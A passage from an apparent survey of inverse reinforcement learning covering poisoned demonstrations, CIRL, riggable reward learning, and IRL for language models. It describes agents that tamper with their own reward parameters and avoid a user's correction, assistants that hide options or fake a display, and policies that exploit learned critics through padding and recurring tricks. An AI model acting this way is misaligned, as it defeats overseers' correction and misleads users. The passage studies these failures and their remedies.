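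An attacker may also need few recordings. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) studied a helpful teacher who chooses each demonstration to suit a maximum causal entropy learner. After every demonstration, the learner moves its weights towards that demonstration's features. A teacher who knows the learner's weights and how it updates them can bring its performance within ε of her own, where ε here is the target error. The number of demonstrations she needs grows only as log(1/ε), so reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about as many extra demonstrations as reducing it from 1 to 0.1. In a driving simulator, a teacher who could only test the learner from time to time did nearly as well.

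Kamalaruban and colleagues remark that this speed suggests the learner is vulnerable to poisoning. The update does not depend on the teacher's motives, so a hostile teacher could presumably steer the learner just as fast. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their theorem also assumes a teacher with more control than most attackers would have. She supplies every demonstration, has suitable ones available at each step, and teaches a learner whose reward function can express her goal. An attacker who controls only some of the recordings must also outweigh the honest ones. In the joystick example, it would take three planted shower choices to cancel three honest kitchen choices.

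Some tasks are probably harder to poison than others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) shows this for attackers who alter the reward signal. Whether they can impose a chosen policy with little tampering depends on how that policy relates to the features of the environment. The result does not cover altered demonstrations, but it suggests that factors other than the share of bad data also matter.

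### Demonstrators who chase a metric

Suppose a cleaning agency pays its staff according to readings from a badge with the same faulty sensor as the robot. The staff soon discover that they earn more for a minute in the shower than for a minute of scrubbing, so they spend more time in the shower. A robot that uses IRL to learn from recordings of their work will infer that being in the shower is better than scrubbing, because IRL has recovered the badge's reward quite accurately, including the fault.

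None of the methods above would catch this. The staff are skilled at what they are doing, so the designers might well declare them nearly optimal. A ranking by pay would put the worst offenders at the top. A robust learner would ignore the one cleaner who still scrubs, because the others all respond to the same badge and so agree with one another.

Their agreement also looks like much stronger evidence than it is. If ten cleaners each choose the shower and the learner treats their choices as independent, with β at 2, the odds in favour of the shower are e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. But their choices reveal only what the sensor reads. In the earlier example, that reading provided evidence of 100 to 1, and ten people following it add no further evidence.

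Learning from human players looked like a good remedy for the boat race because most players were trying to finish it. If they had been paid for each point, more of them might have circled in the lagoon instead.

### Collecting recordings that designers can trust

Designers can prevent some of these problems during data collection by finding out who made each recording and how it reached them. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that human feedback for language models typically comes from users "in the wild", which lets attackers try to make the learned reward favour a particular demographic group or political entity. Honest recordings can also be corrupted later. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) tests its method on data with noise in the recorded states, as a failing sensor might produce, and with parts of the sequence in the wrong order. Knowing who made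 each recording also lets designers count people instead of files, so that a thousand recordings from one account don't outweigh fifty from fifty households.

The demonstrators' pay and prospects should not depend on the metric that IRL is meant to check. The agency could pay its cleaners by the hour and withhold the badge readings from their managers. This condition matters just as much when the demonstrator is a language model trained on the metric.

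Sources should also be independent, meaning that they wouldn't all make the same error for the same reason. Ten cleaners from one agency may share a training video, a faulty badge and a manager, so demonstrations from five cleaners at different agencies could be better evidence.

Finally, designers need some recordings they have checked themselves. These serve much the same purpose as a safe state in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. Random checks can also reveal how bad the rest of the data is. If 5 percent of a large collection is false, a random sample of 59 recordings has a 95 percent chance of including at least one false one, though the checker still has to recognise it. The trusted recordings must also cover the situations that matter, which recordings from the showroom kitchen would not.

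## When the learner can influence or misread the human

A robot that learns while it works in the flat can change the behaviour from which it infers the owner's reward, unlike one that learns only from old recordings. For example, the owner may walk round it, correct it or wait for it to leave.

### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this kind of learning as a game between a person and a robot. It begins with two objections to a robot that watches people and adopts the reward it infers. The first is that a robot that sees somebody make coffee every morning should not want coffee for itself. Having the robot maximise the person's reward instead of copying it fixes this easily. The second, harder objection is that IRL assumes people do the task efficiently, and an efficient demonstration is a poor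 way to teach. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and let it try.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is an MDP with two players, a person and a robot, whose actions together affect the next state. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which the person knows and the robot doesn't. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see each other's choice. They share the same reward, but the robot's policy depends only on the states and actions it has seen, so there is no reward signal for a broken sensor to falsify. Because the reward is shared, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so neither aim has to be specified separately.

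An example with office supplies shows why a good teacher may not act like an expert. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 of one item or 50 of each. An expert, in the paper's sense, maximises only the reward from her own turn.

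If θ is 0.49, an expert makes two staples. A robot that expects an expert infers only that θ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. The total reward is 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She loses 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each gives a higher total for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

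Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration on a simulated grid, where a program played the person and a maximum entropy learner played the robot. In one example, the expert program went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teaching program visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the learner did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations.

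They therefore expect experienced users to teach, so a model that assumes people act efficiently will be wrong about some of the most helpful people. In their test this did no harm, because the teacher knew how the learner worked and tailored the demonstration to it. The owner of the flat doesn't know how the robot learns. If she walks into the bathroom to show it where the mop is, a robot that assumes she acts efficiently may conclude that she likes being there.

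The game is easier to solve than most games with private information, because θ is the only thing the person knows that the robot doesn't. A single planner can find the best pair of policies by tracking the state and the robot's beliefs about θ. But this assumes that the two players agree on a plan beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) instead studies a setting in which the learner commits to a policy at the start of each episode and its partner responds. This learner could vary its policy and see how the partner adapts, so its influence can provide evidence as well as cause errors.

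### Can a cooperative learner be fooled?

Everitt and colleagues report that safety researchers disagree about whether corrupted rewards threaten CIRL agents. Some argue that such an agent uses what it perceives only as evidence about the true reward, so it has no incentive to corrupt that evidence, just as a person checking whether she has a fever gains nothing by cooling the thermometer. Others reply that the agent never sees the reward, only the action that is best for the person, which is a function of the reward. So, they say, if the agent can misperceive that action, it is as exposed to corruption as any RL agent.

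The 2017 paper supports the second group with an example that has two states, which can represent a kitchen and a bathroom. At each step the robot can go to the kitchen, go to the bathroom, or wait and let the owner steer with two buttons, one for each room. The kitchen button is more likely than the bathroom button to take the robot to the kitchen, but the robot doesn't know how reliable either button is. When it waits in the bathroom, it always records that the owner pressed the bathroom button, yet it ends up in the kitchen half the time, and two hypotheses explain this.

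| | The receiver is faulty in the bathroom | The receiver works |
|---|---|---|
| Room she prefers | Kitchen | Bathroom |
| Button she presses | Kitchen | Bathroom |
| Button the robot records | Bathroom | Bathroom |
| Chance of moving to the kitchen | One half | One half |

Both hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so the odds between them never change. If the robot initially considers a working receiver ten times as likely as a faulty one, it will still do so after a million presses, and so it settles in the bathroom. If the receiver is actually faulty, and the kitchen is worth 1 a minute to her and the bathroom 0, the robot loses 1 a minute forever, the largest loss possible.

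Waiting in the kitchen doesn't help, because her buttons don't affect where the robot goes from there and her presses therefore reveal no preference. All the evidence about the two rooms comes from the corrupt one, so the condition Everitt and colleagues give for learning the true reward is not met.

The shower robot needed only one false reading to go wrong. Here, the receiver has to be faulty, the unknown reliability of a button has to hide the fault exactly, and the kitchen has to be uninformative. Everitt and colleagues accept that CIRL agents may therefore be less vulnerable than RL agents. An engineer could test the buttons and then tell from the robot's record which one she had been pressing. If the kitchen button worked half the time, for example, the bathroom button would have to lead to the kitchen less often than that.

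The robot goes to the bathroom because it believes she wants it there, not in order to garble her button presses. The argument about motives therefore still holds in this example, but it offers less protection than it seemed to, because the robot stays just as long as one with a broken reward sensor would.

### Learning processes that an agent can steer

Whether an agent has a motive to interfere with its evidence depends on how it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. The paper defines a learning process as a rule that assigns a probability to each reward function, given everything the agent has done and observed. The agent tries to score well on whatever reward function the rule ends up with. If its actions can affect the result, it may do best by steering the rule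 towards a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer settles the child's reward function. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child gets 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". What the child can do to its own reward depends on what the parents would say:

- If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, the learning process is *uninfluenceable*. The answer reveals a fact that was already settled, and it doesn't matter whom the child asks.
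- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this, the process is *riggable*. The child picks its own reward by picking a parent, and it asks the mother.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is *unriggable* but still influenceable. Whichever parent the child asks, the average result is half banker and half doctor. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.

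Formally, a process is unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is uninfluenceable if the probability of each reward function R can be written as

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | history)

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions can then change what it knows about μ, but not which reward goes with each μ. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

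Rigging can lead an agent to do worse on every reward function it might learn. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored one point higher on both the banker's reward and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way.

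Unriggable processes can still lead to bad behaviour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the swap, the agent is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

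Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid containing two parents the agent could ask about its career, money worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent kept a reward that was half banker's and half doctor's. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. It took the money, scoring 4.9 on its mixed reward but −0.1 on the doctor's reward, on which it could have scored 0.9. A cleaning robot built the same way might stay out of the kitchen whenever its owner was about to show it that she wants the oven cleaned.

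Their remedy is to make the reward depend on what would have happened if the agent had followed some fixed policy. They give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward written in an envelope. If somebody wrote the reward an hour ago, the agent can't influence it. If somebody will write it an hour from now, the agent can write in the envelope itself. But if the agent is told to maximise what somebody *would have written* had it never been switched on, writing in the envelope doesn't change its reward.

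On the grid, the fixed policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the correct reward was whatever she would say. When the parents' answers were independent and equally likely, an ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer. Judged by the mother's answer, the ordinary agent averaged 2.45, while the counterfactual agent, which asked the mother, averaged 5.0.

The remedy requires the agent to work out what would have happened and designers to choose a sensible fixed policy, just as somebody had to decide that the mother's answer was the one that counted. It also conflicts with the ability to correct an agent later. Armstrong and colleagues remark that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging must settle a great deal in advance.

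### The incentive to tamper with feedback

Armstrong and colleagues compare riggability to an incentive for feedback tampering, which *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues trace this incentive in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it observes the reward

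d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so d should be 1 and r should be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with d = −1 and r = 1. If it visits the user, she corrects both numbers. It can also walk round her, and it can flip either number between 1 and −1 by stepping on a particular square. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, its main options are as follows.

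| What the agent does | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and delivers the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets d and r to 1 and delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary RL agent that plans well enough takes the last option. The designers wanted its actions to affect the reward only by moving diamonds. But its actions also affect d and r, which determine every later reward, so the agent gets more reward by changing them than by delivering the diamond. It also gets more reward by avoiding the user, because her correction would reduce what it can get from the rocks.

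One way to remove the incentive is what Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, of which CIRL is an example. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward, which it doesn't know, and uses the user's feedback only to learn about it. Since the feedback no longer sets the reward, changing the feedback can't increase the reward, and the agent's only remaining reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. This is a precise version of the argument that a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt its evidence. It holds if the feedback does not itself change the world or the reward, and carries no information about how the world works.

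Even an agent that acts only to get better information may do so in unacceptable ways. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user about her preferences.

Another weakness is that the designers have to specify how the user's feedback relates to the intended reward, because the agent never observes that reward and so cannot learn the relation from experience. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving the relation from the assumption that the user acts rationally or Boltzmann-rationally, but Everitt and colleagues point out that feedback the agent has tampered with need not fit that assumption.

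For example, a robot with no motive to corrupt the evidence might still do so by parking in the kitchen doorway while it mops the hall, which makes the owner fetch water from the bathroom instead. A learner that assumes she could have gone to either room will count each trip as evidence that she prefers the bathroom, just as it would misjudge the woman who had never seen the steam mop.

The counterfactual remedy applies here too. The agent maximises the reward function that the user's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The designers then don't have to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward, as long as the agent can learn how the user responds. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

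### When a helpful assistant hides things

An assistant may have reason to interfere with what a person sees even if it shares her goals exactly. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) extends CIRL to cases where each player sees only part of the situation. In the paper, an action interferes with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but given her strictly more information.

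An assistant can interfere with what a person observes in order to pass on information. In one example, a person asks her computer for a list of the available versions of a program. Her assistant knows which ones are compatible with her other software but can't tell her, so the best it can do is hide the incompatible ones. Every optimal pair of policies in this example involves hiding something. If she knows that the assistant does this, she learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that an optimal assistant never needs to interfere if it knows nothing that she doesn't, or if it can send her unlimited messages without penalty. They still expect interference in practice, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

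An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees in order to learn what she wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers built for ordinary processing, and the assistant needs to know whether she would prefer one built for graphics. If she simply picks her favourite and the display is accurate, her choice won't reveal this. The assistant can find out by making one of the computers look like a graphics machine. This is the paper's most important example for IRL, because the assistant creates a false situation to obtain a demonstration. It wouldn't need to do this if it and the human could tell each other what they know, so designers have a good reason to let a robot ask questions.

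The last motive comes from human error. Suppose a person must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives her the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she picks it 98 percent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she picks the better setting 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7. Her average is then 3.86, so the assistant does slightly better by showing her only the summary.

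Emmons and colleagues simulated the trade-off with five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person saw the first number for every product, while the assistant saw the second for some products and could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it could usefully hide, up to a point.

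The best policy also depended on how reliably the person chose. When she chose almost at random and the assistant knew two of its numbers, the best policy was to hide four products, which made the choice for her. By direct calculation, this raises the expected value from 1.0 to about 1.21. But a person who always picks the best number she can see gets 1.33 with nothing hidden, so hiding four products would leave her worse off. The simulation used no human subjects, and real people may react badly if they find out that an assistant hides things from them.

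These results make interference hard to judge from outside. A robot that closes the bathroom door before the owner walks past may be sparing her a pointless decision or preventing her from seeing that the floor is flooded. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose any interference and let users override it. An IRL system would also need a record of the interference, since it can't interpret the owner's choices correctly without knowing what she could see when she made them.

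### What changes with recordings made beforehand

A robot can't influence the demonstrations if designers collect them all before switching it on. It could still steer the result, though, if it can alter the files or choose which ones it learns from. The protection also lasts only until the next round of recording, because once the owner lives with the robot, new footage will show her stepping round it, tidying up before it arrives and avoiding the doorways it blocks. Everitt and colleagues expect many of their results on tampering to carry over in some form to agents that collect data and learn from it in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

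A robot can still misread recordings made in advance. If the faulty receiver in the bathroom had supplied the recordings, the same two explanations would fit them equally well. Misreading may even be harder to correct, because a robot that learns from old footage can't ask the owner what she meant or try something and see how she reacts. An attacker can also still plant recordings, since altering a file doesn't require the robot's help.

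Recordings also go out of date. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as fixed, as does most work on IRL, but people change their minds. Suppose the owner sends the robot to the kitchen once a day for a year, then decides she wants it in the bathroom instead. A learner that assumes a fixed reward and weights every choice equally will need another year of bathroom choices before it considers the two rooms equally likely to be her preference. If it halves the weight of each choice every 30 days, it will need only about a month. But a month of misread or manipulated behaviour would then be enough to mislead it too.

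Designers could apply the counterfactual remedy in practice by recording a few households that have no robot, which would keep the data up to date. These recordings would show how people's habits change without the robot's influence. However, they would reveal little about one particular owner, and some of her new preferences may exist only because she has a robot. If the robot does the washing up, she may reasonably stop caring how many plates she uses, and people without a robot cannot demonstrate that change.

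## Language models trained on rewards inferred from demonstrations

Applying IRL to language models avoids one of its usual difficulties, because the learner knows exactly what each action leads to. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action only adds a token. The learner can also try out any number of answers without damaging anything.

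Developers usually train a model on demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability the model assigns to each token of an expert's answer. This is behavioural cloning, so the model can drift from the expert's behaviour when it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. IRL methods infer a reward from the expert's answers and then use it to train the model on its own answers.

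### From expert answers to a reward

Most of these methods share the same mathematics. They treat a whole answer a to a question q as one action with a reward r(a, q). A model that maximised this reward without restraint could drift into strange text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the model as it was before this training. The policy π then maximises

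average of r(a, q) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, derive the best policy for any given reward. Written out in full, the objective is the average of r − λ log π + λ log π_ref over the policy's answers. Now define a new distribution

π*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) × exp(r(a, q)/λ) / Z(q)

where Z(q) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into −λ × KL(π ‖ π*) + λ log Z(q). The policy can't affect the last term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is π* itself. In other words, it is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/λ). This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, except that equal rewards produce the reference model's habits instead of random choice.

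Suppose somebody asks how to remove limescale from a shower screen, and the reference model recommends bleach 80 percent of the time and vinegar 20 percent. Vinegar dissolves limescale and bleach doesn't, so let the reward be 1 for vinegar and 0 for bleach. With λ at 0.25, the best policy multiplies the odds of vinegar by e⁴, or about 55, which raises them from 0.25 to 13.7. It therefore recommends vinegar 93 percent of the time.

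IRL runs this calculation backwards. If experts recommend vinegar 93 percent of the time, the reward for vinegar must be 1 higher than the reward for bleach. In general, the learner looks for the reward under which π* would be most likely to produce the experts' answers. The log-probability of an expert answer is log π_ref + r/λ − log Z. The first term doesn't depend on the reward, and the slope of log Z is the average slope of r/λ over the policy's own answers, which leaves

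gradient = (1/λ) × (average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over policy answers)

Here ∇r is the gradient of the reward with respect to its parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the formula becomes the gradient from maximum entropy IRL, which is the demonstrated features minus the expected features. The learner raises the reward for what experts write, lowers it for what the policy writes, trains the policy on the new reward and repeats. If the policy still recommends vinegar only 20 percent of the time, it falls short of the experts' rate by 0.73, so the learner raises the reward for vinegar.

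A reward for answers also suits models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Expert answers often come without reasoning. Fine-tuning such a model on answers alone would require adding up the probability of each answer over every possible line of reasoning, which Cai and colleagues call impractical. With an inferred reward, the model can generate its own reasoning and learn from the scores of the resulting answers.

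But most datasets contain only one expert answer to each question. The learner can't count how often experts recommend vinegar, so it has to find a feature that expert answers to thousands of different questions share and the policy's answers lack. That feature might be accuracy, or it might be length, layout or a favourite phrase, which are much easier to detect.

### A critic that compares two answers

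Cai and colleagues propose RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), in which a critic provides the reward. The critic and the policy are the same language model given different instructions. In the simplest version, the critic reads one answer and labels it as the expert's or the policy's. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct label, and the policy receives 1 whenever the critic labels its answer as the expert's. As in GAIL, once the policy's answers resemble the expert's, the critic can only guess, so the reward becomes noisy.

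RARO therefore shows the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question. The critic reasons in writing, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. In the two mathematical tasks below, a tie earned the critic 0.55 and the policy 0.6, so the critic does best to declare a tie unless it has more than a 55 percent chance of picking correctly. A tie also earns the policy more than the 0.5 it would average against a critic that guessed.

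The policy can exploit a critic that forgets. Cai and colleagues saw their policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once it no longer appeared in the critic's training. They therefore stored all the policy's past answers in a replay buffer and drew half of the critic's training pairs from it. Without the buffer, the critic's own rewards swung severely after about 300 training steps, and it eventually labelled every pair a tie.

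Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models, which had not previously learned to reason at length. In Countdown, the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 maths problems. In the poetry task, the model writes a poem to a prompt, and GPT-5 judges whether it is better than the expert's poem. Where possible, they also trained a model with a verifier, a program that checks whether each answer is correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the first two tasks and of wins for the third.

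| Task and model size | Before training | Best rival without a verifier | RARO | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | 44.2 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none exists |

RARO beat the best rival by 13.7, 8.2 and 19.1 points. It achieved 94 percent of the improvement from training with a verifier on Countdown and 60 percent on DeepMath. It needed more training steps than training with a verifier did, and each step took 15 to 32 percent longer.

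These are good results, but the mathematical tasks make exploitation unusually difficult. The expert answers in DeepMath are the dataset's own correct answers, so the critic is always given a correct answer alongside the policy's and can do much of its judging by checking whether the two match. Poetry has no correct answers to check against, and there the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated during training. The poems' validation scores also oscillated, although they rose overall.

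For every method, Cai and colleagues kept the version of the model that scored best on validation data. Selecting a model this way is standard practice, but it again requires a trustworthy measure of quality.

Removing individual safeguards also lowered RARO's score. On DeepMath with the smallest model, the full method scored 41.3 percent, compared with 35.7 for supervised fine-tuning. The score fell to 38.6 without the tie option, 36.9 without the pairwise comparison, and 35.4 without the replay buffer, which is no better than fine-tuning.

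Unlike GAIL's discriminator, the critic remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 57.8 to 68.4 percent. But they found no compact, stable set of rules that explains what the critic rewards, and they note that it may reward very different answers at different points in training.

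### A reward built from eight named features

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, make the reward easier to inspect by limiting what it can depend on. Their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), describes each answer by eight numbers:

- a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score, which another language model assigns
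- the shares of five topics, which a statistical method finds from words that tend to occur together
- the length in tokens

A discriminator then estimates the probability D that an answer with these features came from the expert. It uses logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it into a probability:

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−weighted sum))

The inputs are the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 terms. The reward is log D, and anyone can read the weights to see what raises it.

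The policy's answers change during training, so PARED refits the discriminator for each new batch. Each refit gives half the weight to the original data and half to recent policy answers and the matching demonstrations.

In the main experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to answer the same prompts differently for adults and for children. Training used 4,000 demonstrations and a separate discriminator for each audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers excluded pairs on which its verdicts disagreed.

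| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, without building a separate reward model. Here, each pair contained a demonstration and a worse answer from a model.

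For reward hacking, the most interesting comparison is between the methods in the second and last rows, which use the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Maximizing the two scores left the model worse than fine-tuning alone, while PARED improved it. A model can raise its harmlessness score by refusing nearly everything, which an expert doesn't do. PARED's discriminator includes squares and products of the scores, so its reward can peak at the demonstrations' typical level of caution and fall if the model becomes more cautious than that.

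However, the advantage did not carry over when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3. Fine-tuning alone won 50.1 percent of comparisons, PARED raised this to 61.8 percent, and training directly on the two scores raised it to 75.9 percent. PARED also worked better after fine-tuning than in place of it. A Qwen model trained with PARED but no fine-tuning won 72.1 percent of its comparisons.

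The short list of features also limits what the reward can express. If experts check their facts and the policy doesn't, PARED can detect the difference only as far as it affects the helpfulness score. And if the scoring model rates flattery as helpful, the feature is corrupted, like the robot's detector for "in the kitchen". The demonstrations still offer some protection, because a policy that used flattery to get higher helpfulness scores than the expert would become easy to tell apart from the expert, and the next refit could make the reward penalise it.

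### Who wrote the demonstrations

Language models rather than people wrote PARED's demonstrations, despite the paper's title. Wiliński and colleagues instructed GPT-5.1 to write for adults or for children and recorded its answers. In a further experiment, they used demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2. They list the lack of human data as one of the limits of their evidence.

The inferred reward therefore explains how GPT-5.1 behaves under those instructions. A person's intentions affect it only indirectly, through the wording of the instructions and the rewards GPT-5.1's developers used in training. If that training taught GPT-5.1 to pad its answers, IRL would infer a reward that favours padding, because that reward explains the demonstrations. As with the cleaners who follow a faulty badge, having many demonstrations adds little protection, because all 4,000 came from one model.

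RARO's experiments used solutions to Countdown puzzles written by GPT-5 and the answers that came with the DeepMath dataset. They also used about 40,000 poems by human poets from the Poetry Foundation's website. GPT-5 wrote a prompt to fit each finished poem, so the poems show what published poets write but not how a poet would carry out somebody else's request.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used three sets of worked solutions. People wrote the solutions to GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. Language models wrote the solutions to MMLU-Pro's scientific questions and MedReason's medical questions, and doctors then checked the medical solutions.

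Demonstrations generated by models are a fair test of whether an algorithm can recover what a competent demonstrator was doing. They are much weaker evidence that it can recover what people want, because one model under one set of instructions is probably more consistent than a crowd of human writers.

### How a policy exploits an inferred reward

A critic learns whatever separates the expert's answers from the policy's, and this may have little to do with quality. Suppose 60 percent of expert answers contain a bulleted list, only 20 percent of the policy's do, and nothing else distinguishes them. The best discriminator then scores an answer with a list at 0.75 and an answer without one at 0.33. A policy that trains on this score will put a list in every answer. Its reward keeps rising after it passes the experts' rate of 60 percent, even though its answers may be getting worse. A rise in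 the learned reward while true performance falls is called over-optimisation.

Refitting the discriminator corrects the excess. Once every policy answer has a list, an answer with one scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 1) = 0.375 and an answer without one scores 1, so the policy now gets a higher reward for leaving lists out. The scores are equal only when the policy uses lists 60 percent of the time, as the experts do. Refitting stops the policy from using lists more often than the experts, but it still trains the policy to copy a habit that may have no value.

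A control experiment by Wiliński and colleagues suggests that much of what a discriminator detects is which model wrote an answer. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the discriminator scores a randomly chosen demonstration above a randomly chosen comparison answer, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Their discriminators separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from the answers of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, with an AUC of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions for adults or children and one without, the AUC was only 0.676. Even without those instructions, GPT-5.1 probably also writes better answers than the smaller model, so style doesn't account for the whole difference between the two figures.

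The score was also only modestly useful for choosing between answers from the same model. GPT-OSS-20B generated 16 answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring answer beat a randomly chosen alternative in 58.2 percent of comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 answers were often too similar for any selection to help much.

### Length as a loophole

The same paper contains a direct test of over-optimisation. The researchers fitted PARED's discriminator once, to answers from the fine-tuned Qwen model, and then froze it while the policy trained. They compared this with the normal method, in which the discriminator keeps changing.

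The frozen discriminator's weights showed in advance that longer answers could score higher. Length, measured as tokens divided by 2,048, had a weight of 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, and squared length had weights of 2.75 and 0.88. For adults, when an answer grows from 574 to 1,480 tokens, these two terms alone multiply the odds that it is the expert's by about 10. Length also interacts with other features, so its full effect varies from answer to answer.

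The policy's answers grew by that amount. The table shows the main results.

| | Frozen discriminator | Refitted discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Average length at the start of training | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length at the end | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The policy with the frozen reward ended up writing answers nearly three times as long as the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens. An AUC of 0.076 means that the frozen discriminator rated the policy's answer as more expert-like than a demonstration more than nine times out of ten. Yet the policy's win rate had fallen well below the 79.0 percent of the fine-tuned model it started from.

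An AUC far below 0.5 is a useful warning because developers can compute it without knowing the true reward, using only demonstrations they kept out of training. An agent that outscores its demonstrators by a wide margin may have surpassed them or found a loophole, and someone should read its answers to find out which.

Leaving length out of the features worked about as well as refitting. With the other seven features, the frozen discriminator led to a win rate of 83.7 percent and the refitted one to 84.6 percent, so refitting made a large difference only when the reward contained a loophole. Unlike leaving length out, refitting doesn't require anyone to know about the loophole beforehand. The policy that started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one showed no such growth in length, even with a frozen reward.

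The success of refitting is hard to interpret from win rates alone. If PARED works by making the policy resemble the expert, the policy's features should move closer to those of the demonstrations. They did when training started from the original Qwen model. When it started from the fine-tuned model, a statistical measure of the distance rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236, although the judge preferred the resulting answers. Wiliński and colleagues accept that part of the measured gain may come from the judge's preference for a certain style or for longer answers.

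### Training pairs that hide the writer

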